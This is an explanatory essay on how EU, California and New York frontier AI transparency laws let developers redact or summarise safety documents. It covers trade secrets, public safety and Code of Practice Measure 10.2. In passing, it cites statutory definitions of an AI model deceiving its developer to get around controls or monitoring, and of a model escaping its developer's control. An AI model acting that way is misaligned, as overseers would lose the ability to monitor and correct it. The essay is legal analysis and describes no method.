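# Confidentiality and redaction clauses in frontier AI transparency laws

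## The three regimes and the documents they require

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how they assess and limit severe risks, and to disclose this to the public, a regulator, or both. At the end of 2026, the main ones are the European Union's AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply; California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53); and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Each allows some of the material to be kept from the public, but they differ in what a developer may withhold and how fully it must explain doing so. These differences considerably affect how much outsiders know about a model's dangers.

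### Why safety documents contain secrets

Publishing some of what a developer writes about safety could do harm. If a company tests whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, a full account of the test would include the questions, the answers that experts counted as correct, and the steps at which the model was most useful. Together these would be close to a set of instructions. If the company's engineers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals, publishing it before they have fixed the problem would help other researchers, but it would also help anyone who wants to misuse the model. California and New York both require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and a thief could learn from a complete description what protections to expect.

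Other passages are sensitive for commercial reasons. A model's behavior depends on its training, so a thorough risk assessment often has to describe the training method, which a competitor could then copy.

Outsiders still have good reasons to want the full text. They cannot check a company's statement that a model poses little biological risk without knowing which tests the company ran and what score would have worried it. The full text also matters legally in California and New York, where a large developer faces a fine if it breaks its own written safety rules. If the published copy omits the test score at which the developer promised to hold a model back, readers cannot tell whether it kept the promise. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. It also found that the major developers already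 published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The developer usually decides what to redact, and readers can't tell from the page whether a redaction hides an exploit or an embarrassing fact. Much of the law on this subject is meant to address that problem.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the European and American rules in a guide that it updated in July 2026. According to the guide, the EU duties cover every company that has used or expects to use more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model for the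 EU market. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total roughly measures the size of a training run. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, can exempt a model above the threshold or bring in one below it.

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers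 related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first choice and the formal powers as a fallback. The AI Office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

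The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but most of the safety documents come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, companies write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out their general rules for assessing and reducing severe risks, and a Model Report on the risks and safeguards of each new model. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and others have to persuade the Commission some other way.

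Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's regularly updated web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Probably well under 21 companies owe the AI Office a Model Report, because the safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is optional for signatories that neither have nor plan such a model.

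Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported in *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A year later, METR still counted Meta among the companies that had declined. The Act still binds Meta, but the Code and its Measure 10.2, on publishing summaries of safety documents, do not.

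### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU figure. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to this group. Other frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a short notice when they release a model, giving details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but they do not have to publish a framework.

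The law covers catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU covers a wider range of risks, including harmful manipulation. The California Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the confidential filings. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

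New York adopted nearly the same law in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed its replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the old article with one that repeats California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Unlike California's law, it requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports where California allows 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact for the state, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

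A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) administers the law and can write regulations under it, and the Attorney General enforces it in court. By November 2026 the DFS office had opened registration, and that month Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). No developer owes New York a framework or an incident report until January, so any evidence of how companies use the state redaction rules has to come from California.

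Illinois has passed a closely related law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require a yearly independent audit and the publication of a redacted copy of the auditor's report by developers, according to METR.

### Four kinds of material

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. It found that all of them include a published safety framework, and that developers can often publish a redacted or summarized version. The rules cover much more than frameworks, and the material falls into four kinds according to who gets to read it. The EU column below follows METR's guide and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The other two columns follow the statutes.

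| Kind of material | EU (signatories of the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | A summary of the Framework, if and as far as assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it | The framework, on the developer's website; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | As in California, but "in detail" |
| Published reports on models | A summary of the Model Report, on the same condition | A transparency report at or before release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | As in California |
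| Confidential filings | To the AI Office: the full Framework, the Model Report, and serious incident reports within 2 to 15 days | To OES: critical safety incident reports within 15 days, and internal-use summaries, normally every three months | To the DFS office: critical safety incident reports within 72 hours, and internal-use summaries, normally every three months |
| Records that stay with the developer | Model documentation and detailed safety records, for at least ten years | The text behind any redaction, for five years; the full assessments behind the published summaries | As in California |

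The regimes differ most in the first row. In California, the developer publishes its framework and may redact passages. In the EU, the company sends the unredacted Framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and the public may get a summary or nothing.

Two of the confidential filings need explaining. A critical safety incident, in both states, is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
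- a catastrophic risk actually comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and the model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth needs no victim, so a developer could owe the state a report about something that happened entirely inside its own offices.

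A transparency report comes only with a model's release, but a developer may use the model in its own research for months before then. Both states therefore require large developers to submit internal-use summaries, which cover any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from such use. In California, a developer may set a different reasonable schedule by notifying OES in writing, but in New York the DFS office must agree to it.

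The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for a new model (last row), but neither law routinely requires them to file the full assessments, so the longest and most informative documents may never leave the company.

### Redaction and official secrecy

A redaction clause governs the first two kinds of material, which are published. A redaction is the removal of a passage from a document before publication (the EU Code calls it a "removal"). Both states allow redactions on a few grounds, including trade secrets and public safety. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training technique on a server that few employees can open would normally qualify, but not after the company had presented it at a conference.

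All three regimes accept summaries for at least part of what they make public, so a company can often withhold a detail without invoking a redaction clause. For example, a developer can write in a transparency report that the model "performed below our threshold" and leave out the test score. Readers can see that something is missing when a score is blacked out, but not when it is omitted this way.

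With confidential filings, the developer hands over the information and the officials who receive it must keep it secret. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes this duty in the EU. California and New York tell their agencies to limit access to the internal-use reports, and they add a public-records exemption, which lets an agency refuse requests for documents it holds. Without an exemption, a journalist could ask OES for an incident report under the California Public Records Act and might well get it. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any such limit, and the Legislature's stated reason was that publishing these filings could put the public at risk or make it harder to deal with an incident. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from Article 6 of the Public Officers Law, the state's freedom-of-information statute.

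Rules on redaction and official confidentiality do little for the fourth kind of material, because the developer has neither published it nor given it to officials. The important questions are whether a regulator can demand this material and whether the developer still has it when the demand comes.

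## What California and New York let developers redact

Developers may redact their published safety documents on five grounds. Section 22757.12(f)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code allows redactions "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey another federal or state law. Section 1421(5)(a) of New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the same grounds in the same order and almost the same words.

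The redaction clauses cover only published frameworks and transparency reports, not the confidential filings. A developer that redacts something must describe and justify the redaction in the published copy, as far as it safely can.

### The five grounds

Trade secrets are probably the broadest ground for redaction. A risk assessment might reveal trade secrets such as an unpublished training method, the computing power behind a model, or an unusually efficient way of testing it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Julius Hattingh, 2025) adds research ideas, system prompts and knowledge of what does not work, and argues that even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret. The ground doesn't cover what competitors already know, or facts that are merely embarrassing. It is also narrower than "intellectual property", which includes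 patents, and patents are public.

The cybersecurity ground matters most for the part of the framework that describes how the developer protects unreleased model weights. A developer could reasonably redact the layout of the network that holds the weights, or a flaw it has not yet fixed. In a letter included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups compared a detailed description to a bank posting a blueprint of its security cameras online. A bank can tell its customers that it has cameras and guards without publishing the blueprint. Similarly, a developer can state that no employee can copy the weights alone, and leave out the software that enforces this rule. The ground covers only the developer's own cybersecurity, so to redact a weakness in a customer's systems, the developer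 would have to rely on the public safety ground.

The public safety ground for redaction covers the most dangerous material, such as test questions about pathogens or wording that gets past a model's refusals. Neither state sets a minimum level of harm. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 wrote that developers can usually publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should take care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities. The trade groups quoted this sensible distinction in their letter. Redacting a method that anyone can find in a journal does not protect the public, and public alarm at a bad test result is not a danger to public safety.

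National security overlaps with public safety. It most naturally applies to material connected with the US government, such as the results of a test that drew on classified information about nuclear weapons. But the text doesn't require the government to have classified anything, and a developer can rely on its own view of what would harm national security, which few companies are well placed to judge. The ground also covers only the United States, so a developer could redact a sensitive finding shared by British officials only if publishing it would also harm American security or endanger the public.

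The last ground applies when another American law forbids publication. For example, privacy law might protect people whose records appear in a test, and federal law restricts the release of classified information. A duty under the EU's data protection rules is not enough by itself. The other law must require secrecy, not just permit it. Trade secret law lets a company publish its own secrets, so a developer can't use this ground to get around the limits of the first ground.

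### Two definitions of a trade secret

Neither act defines "trade secret". A California court would probably borrow the definition in section 3426.1 of the state's Civil Code, although that definition applies only to the trade secret statute that contains it. Under it, information must have actual or potential value because it is secret, and the developer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

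New York has no equivalent statute. Its courts use a common-law (judge-made) test from the *Restatement of Torts*, a 1939 summary of American law. Under this test, a trade secret is a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a company uses in its business and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who lack it. Judges weigh six factors: how widely the information is known outside the business, how widely it is known inside, how well the company guards it, how valuable it is, how much effort or money went into it, and how easily others could acquire or duplicate it.

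The two legal tests should give the same result for most secrets in a safety document. A training method that a company uses every day and shows to few employees would qualify under both. The results could differ for information that the company doesn't use, or that concerns a single event, because the *Restatement* describes a trade secret as something for continuous use in the business. For example, a developer might abandon a training method because it made a model deceptive. Knowing this could save rivals months, so the information has at least potential value and could qualify in California. A New York court might decide that it doesn't qualify because the company never used the method in its business. The court might also reject the result of a single safety test, because it concerns a single event.

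New York's test is therefore probably a little narrower than California's. A developer that wants to publish one document for both states would be safer redacting only what New York allows.

### What "necessary" adds

The acts also don't explain what "necessary" means. On an ordinary reading, a developer may redact only when publication threatens a real harm, and may remove only as much as it takes to prevent that harm. If blacking out one number is enough, the rest of the paragraph should stay. The law firm ZwillGen advises companies to avoid excessive trade secret redactions that could undercut their disclosures.

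Under the state bills, redactions made to protect trade secrets must be necessary, so a developer can break the rule even if it sincerely believes a redaction is necessary. This is stricter than Hattingh's description, written shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, of bills that let developers redact whatever "they consider necessary". In practice, though, the developer makes the first judgment, and the stricter wording matters only if somebody checks whether a redaction was necessary.

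The word "necessary" also limits some grounds for redaction more than others. Whether a security detail must be redacted is a matter of judgment, because publishing it might do a lot of harm or hardly any. But publishing a trade secret always destroys it, so redacting it is always "necessary," however much the public would have learned. Neither act requires the developer to weigh the public's interest against its own. For trade secrets, the word mostly limits how much of the surrounding text the developer can also redact.

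Neither clause requires a developer to restore a redacted passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies. A company might fix a security flaw within a week and leave the description redacted for years. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and any redaction in a newly published version would have to be necessary at that point. But a transparency report covers a single release, so it may never have a second version.

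### Secrets that belong to someone else

Both clauses protect "the frontier developer's" trade secrets (New York has "such frontier developer's"). But developers also hold other companies' secrets, because they license data, buy tests from specialist firms and hire outside evaluators, often under non-disclosure agreements. Neither clause mentions these arrangements.

In a November 2025 article for the *American University Business Law Review*, Andrea Martinez argues that developers may therefore breach their agreements if they redact too little, or face state penalties for noncompliance if they redact too much. Martinez adds that the clause doesn't apply to filings with state agencies, so a developer can't use it to remove a supplier's secrets from an internal-use summary. Non-disclosure agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law compels, but that exception probably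 wouldn't cover the optional disclosures under SB 53.

I think most of this problem goes away on inspection.

 

Optional disclosures don't force a developer to breach the agreement, because it can leave them out without breaking the law. For compulsory disclosures, the usual exception in the agreement should apply. If the supplier's information is a real trade secret, the fifth ground probably helps too, as Martinez acknowledges. State and federal law both prohibit a company from disclosing another's trade secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality, so redacting it is a way "to comply with" the law. Both states also ask for summaries of risk assessments, which a developer can usually write without including a supplier's details.

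A developer might argue that state contract law requires it to redact information that is confidential under a contract but not valuable enough to be a trade secret. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because it would let any two companies create a ground for redaction by signing an agreement. A developer could then hide an unfavorable evaluation by promising the evaluator to keep it confidential. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let contracts override its requirements only if they were between a developer and the federal government, which suggests that its drafters did not mean private agreements to have the same effect. However a court rules, Martinez's advice is sound: new agreements should expressly permit the disclosures that the law requires.

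### A worked example

Suppose a large developer drafts this passage for a transparency report. The example is invented, and the developer wrote the test itself.

> The model correctly answered 64 percent of our 150 questions about failed virus experiments, while specialists averaged 41 percent. The questions, the model answers and the prompting method we used to get this score are below. Our filter for dangerous biology requests missed 3 percent of hired testers' attempts.

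A model's score on a virology test should stay unredacted. California and New York both require a summary of the results, and a rival can learn roughly as much by testing the released model. In New York, a single result might not count as a trade secret. An attacker would learn from the score that the model is good at virology, but not how to do anything harmful.

The developer can redact the test's questions and answers for public safety, because together they amount to a troubleshooting guide for work with viruses. They may also be trade secrets if the test was expensive to build and competitors would want it. The general description (150 questions about failed experiments, with specialists for comparison) reveals little and should normally stay unredacted. Hattingh describes a harder case, in which a new testing procedure is so simple that a competitor could copy it after learning its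 basic premise. The developer could then lawfully redact the whole procedure.

Whether the developer can redact the prompting method depends on what it is. If it is wording that defeats the model's refusals, the developer can redact it to protect public safety. If it is a private technique for getting better answers, it may be a trade secret. But if the developer used a well-known technique, such as asking each question several times and taking the most common answer, it has no ground for redaction. Even if the method is secret, the developer can usually publish a general description of it.

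A developer would probably most like to redact the filter's failure rate. It could redact the requests that got past the filter, but not the rate itself. The developer could argue that publishing the rate encourages attackers to persist, because if each attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. But attackers can find this out by trying, and they can't tell from the rate which requests work. The cybersecurity ground also fits poorly, because both acts use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting model weights from theft or tampering, and this filter controls what users can ask. Damage to the company's reputation is not a ground for redaction.

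These answers matter only if the developer writes the passage. In a transparency report, it could summarize instead and redact nothing, as long as the summary isn't materially misleading. It can summarize less in a New York framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds. If the test's design belongs in the framework, the developer is more likely to need the redaction clause.

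### How California's clause developed

SB 53 originally had no publication duty and therefore no redaction clause. In April 2025, the digest in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed only a public computing project and protections for whistleblowers. The text of 8 July included both a duty to publish safety documents and permission to redact them on the same five grounds as the final law. The Assembly committee's amendments that month did not change the redaction clause.

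The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described the clause imprecisely. In his statement in the July analysis, he said developers would publish their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he told legislators that companies could redact the documents to protect trade secrets. The clause was narrower than a protection for all intellectual property, but it covered more than trade secrets.

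In July, the trade groups asked for the clause to also cover "other confidential or proprietary information", which would have let a developer redact almost anything it preferred not to share. The Legislature did not add those words.

The groups had more success in narrowing what developers had to publish. The July text required a safety protocol "in specific detail", the results of any risk assessment, and the publication of assessments of internal use. By September, the bill no longer required specific detail, the transparency report needed only summaries, and developers would send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing the assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists these among the changes that narrowed the bill. The redaction clause now covered all frontier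 developers rather than only large ones, but the grounds for redaction were the same. The cuts to the required contents let developers keep more secret than most changes to the redaction clause could have.

California's bill already allowed trade secret redactions in early July, before the final negotiations. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* is therefore mistaken to include them in its account of how the final law was weakened, though other protections did shrink late in the process.

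### The dispute over trade secrecy

Hattingh mainly worries that developers will claim too much as trade secrets. The definition is broad, and often no one decides whether something qualifies until the dispute reaches court. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to treat doubtful cases as secrets, especially if it wants to hide the passage for another reason. Companies have made similar claims about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that some courts use in sentencing.

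Valid trade secret claims can also hide important information. Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public must know it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact it on another ground, such as public safety. California's Public Resources Code, for example, already exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy. In the worked example, Hattingh's exception would probably stop the developer from redacting its whole testing procedure for commercial reasons. It would do less where the law asks only for a summary, because the developer could leave the procedure out.

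Developers have a reasonable case for keeping trade secrets as a ground for redaction. A company that spends heavily on a new training or testing method loses much of the benefit if it has to reveal the method to rivals, and may invest less in the next one. Without this ground, developers would also have a strong incentive to write vaguer documents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, thought the clause gave too little protection. In a letter reprinted in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it argued that describing and justifying a redaction could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in September that the state should exempt such information from disclosure instead of making companies justify redacting it.

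Anthropic, however, supported the bill. It told the Assembly committee that the bill would formalize practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. The remaining uncertainty seems to be about how to apply the trade-secret ground for redaction. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* reported in November 2025 that companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under the new law.

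There is also a constitutional argument for letting developers redact trade secrets. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A law that forces a company to publish a secret can amount to a taking, particularly if the company invested on the reasonable expectation that the secret was safe. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to pesticide data. It protected data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not data the company submitted after the law changed and the promise no longer applied.

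Hattingh concludes from that case that if the first AI transparency laws protect every trade secret without exception, developers can later say they relied on that protection, and a state that wants stricter disclosure may face a claim for compensation. Neither California nor New York included a public-interest exception, so developers are already coming to expect that protection in California and will begin to expect it in New York in January.

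## Public summaries under the EU Code of Practice

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice publishes a summary of its safety documents only if, and only to the extent that, publication helps someone assess or reduce a systemic risk. In California and New York, developers instead publish the whole document but may redact parts of it.

Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to publish "a summarised version" of their Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It lets signatories remove some material, sets a minimum for Model Report summaries, and exempts models that are no riskier than a suitable earlier one.

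### When publication is "necessary"

In Measure 10.2, "if" determines whether a signatory publishes, and "insofar as" determines how much. The chapter doesn't explain "necessary". The Code requires publication only where it is necessary, whereas the state laws require it except where redaction is necessary.

Publication can reduce risk. Hospitals and power companies could patch their systems sooner if they were warned that a new model is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. Outside scientists might notice if a developer's biology test was too easy. The March 2025 text in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed benefits of this kind: better public awareness of systemic risks, more resilience against them, and better detection. The final version drops this list, which is still a reasonable guide to what publication is supposed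 to achieve.

The most natural reading of Measure 10.2 is that a model with new risks normally needs a public summary. A signatory could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office receives the full documents and can deal with any problem itself. But the measure would then have no effect, and the drafters would have had no reason to exempt safer models from it. A recital also asks signatories to interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. However, the signatory makes the first judgment about whether a summary is necessary, and nothing in the Code requires it to announce a decision not to publish.

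The measure sets no deadline for publication. Under the March draft, signatories would publish a Framework after giving it to the AI Office, and a Model Report after releasing the model. The final text says only that they will publish, for example on their websites.

A signatory must also publish a new summary when it updates a Model Report, if the public needs the new information, but the Code doesn't say how quickly. The signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due out in less than a month, or the model is about as safe as an earlier one.

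### What a signatory may remove

Signatories may remove material from a summary to avoid undermining their safety or security mitigations (measures that reduce a risk, such as filters and access controls) or to protect "sensitive commercial information".

The first reason covers much of what the state laws put under cybersecurity and public safety. A signatory could leave out its filter's rules or the layout of the network that holds its model weights. Dangerous test material fits the wording less well, because a set of questions and answers about growing viruses could help an attacker without weakening any safeguard. This hardly matters in practice, because a summary wouldn't normally include the questions, and publishing them wouldn't be necessary to reduce a risk.

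The chapter's glossary doesn't define "sensitive commercial information", but the phrase is almost certainly wider than the "trade secrets" that state law protects. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as California does, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder has tried to keep secret. The word "sensitive" doesn't obviously require either condition. If a company has told several customers about a planned product without asking them to keep it confidential, the plan may no longer qualify as a trade secret, but the company could still call it commercially sensitive. It might even try to claim that a test result is commercially sensitive because it would put customers off.

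The separate Transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), refers to "confidential business information or trade secrets", so the drafters had the narrower term available. Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter uses neither phrase. Signatories therefore have something close to the broader ground that trade groups sought in California and didn't get.

Measure 10.2 also sets a looser test than state law, under which a redaction must be "necessary". A removal only has to serve one of the measure's two purposes, and the Code doesn't require the company to give reasons for it.

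Signatories can't use commercial sensitivity to justify removing everything from a Model Report summary. If they publish one, it "will include" high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows any form of the word "including" is the minimum required. A company could therefore remove a score that would reveal its training method, but it would still have to describe what it found about the risk. The Code sets no minimum content for Framework summaries.

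### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. If all its models qualify, it can also skip the Framework summary.

A reference model must have reached the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. There must also be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Finally, the signatory must know the model well, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models. For another developer's model, the signatory needs access to everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.

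Because of this last condition, a company usually can't claim the exemption by pointing to a rival's closed model that seems just as dangerous. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that summaries are due only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, which makes the exemption sound somewhat wider than it is.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

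- The signatory doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory can ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavior or safeguards that it could expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

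A smaller, cheaper version of last year's flagship might well qualify for the exemption, but a new flagship usually shouldn't, because the company built it to beat the old scores. The exemption should therefore have the least effect on the models outsiders most want to read about. Its weakness is that quick benchmarks can miss a dangerous new ability, although the Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

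The signatory decides whether a model qualifies for the exemption. It has to justify the decision in the Model Report, so the AI Office can read the justification and object, but the signatory doesn't need approval in advance. The public may not see the justification, or even learn that the signatory has used the exemption.

Measure 10.2 also doesn't say whether a model must be similarly safe for every risk. A model is similarly safe "with regard to a systemic risk", so it could qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. When the Code excuses a signatory from six-monthly updates on this basis, it requires the model to qualify for every risk that the signatory has identified. The sensible reading is that the same requirement applies to Measure 10.2, since a model that makes biological attacks easier is dangerous even if its hacking ability is ordinary.

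A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that it was more dangerous than the signatory thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or to treat the newer model as subject to the full Code. A public summary could therefore be published long after the newer model's release.

### What the full Model Report contains

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what signatories must include in the Model Report they give to the AI Office. The table compares these requirements with the minimum a signatory must publish when Measure 10.2 requires a summary.

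| Subject | Full Model Report | Public minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The model (7.1) | High-level account of its architecture, capabilities, training method and data; past and expected uses; differences between versions; the principles it should follow, and its system prompt | None |
| Reasons for release (7.2) | Detailed justification for accepting the risks, including safety margins; conditions that would undermine it; how the company made the decision | None |
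| Risk assessment (7.3) | Every relevant test result; how the company ran and scored each test; comparisons with humans where applicable; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant test | High-level description of results |
| Safety mitigations (7.3) | All measures in place, why they are adequate, and their limitations | High-level description |
| Security mitigations (7.3) | Which attackers the company aims to stop; all measures in place, and how they meet that aim | High-level description |
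| Next six months (7.3) | High-level account of the techniques and assets for further development, expected changes in capabilities and behavior, and new safeguards | None |
| Outside reviews (7.4) | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows; an explanation if no outside evaluator took part | None |
| Wider changes in risk (7.5) | Relevant advances, such as a much more efficient architecture or training method, or reasoning that humans find harder to read | None |

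The invented virology test from the previous section shows how much detail a public summary can omit. In the full report, the developer would give the model's and the specialists' scores, the prompting method, the scoring rules, and at least five randomly chosen questions with the model's answers. It would also have to describe the limitations of its filter, which would be hard to do honestly without giving the failure rate. In the public summary, the developer could simply say that the model outperformed specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and that a filter blocks dangerous requests.

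A public summary might contain even less. The Code lets signatories express a risk estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could argue that one word for each risk is a high-level description of its results. I doubt this would satisfy a regulator who takes the measure's purpose seriously, because an outside expert could not assess the results from a single word.

 

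Some of the missing material would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. Random samples from a weapons test could include instructions, and details of a more efficient architecture could help competitors. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish their reasons for release, which would probably be the most useful part for outsiders. These reasons explain why the company thought the risks acceptable and what would change its mind, and a company could usually summarize them without revealing much secret information.

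The random samples also make it much harder for a company to give the AI Office only flattering examples, and the Office can ask for a larger number of samples. The public sees only the examples the company chooses to publish, if any.

Framework summaries can omit important material too. A full Framework defines the levels of capability or risk at which the signatory will add safeguards, and estimates when its models will pass the highest level reached so far. Since Measure 10.2 sets no minimum content for Framework summaries, a signatory could leave out those estimates unless the public needs them to assess or reduce a risk.

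A company is free to publish more. The Code even allows a signatory to deliver its Model Report to the AI Office by sending a link to a public web page.

### How the duty narrowed

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, required signatories to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, but allowed them to make redactions. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers argued that parts of the public transparency commitment fell outside the AI Act and created confidentiality and security problems, though they acknowledged that being allowed to redact gave them some flexibility. Another industry paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the public transparency requirements excessive and complained that writing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work.

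The third draft, in March 2025, added the condition that publication be necessary to assess and mitigate risk. The drafters said they wanted to align the Code more closely with the Act, which is a fair legal point. Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't mention publishing safety documents, so the drafters could justify a publication duty only as a way of dealing with risk.

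The March draft would have required signatories to publish considerably more than the final Code does. They would have had to publish the Framework itself, with redactions, whereas the final Code requires only a summary. For a model, they could have published the Model Report or a similar document, but it had to describe the methods and results of the risk assessment and summarize the reasons for release. The final Code's minimum requirements leave out the methods and the reasons. The March draft also did not exempt similarly safe models from publication. It used that category to decide when a company could go without an outside assessment.

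The rule on redactions also lost its balancing test between March and July. In March, redactions had to be "necessary", either to prevent a substantial increase in systemic risk or to avoid revealing sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit of the publication". A company would have had to weigh its commercial interest against the public's interest in knowing. This test resembles the public-interest exception that Hattingh proposed for American law.

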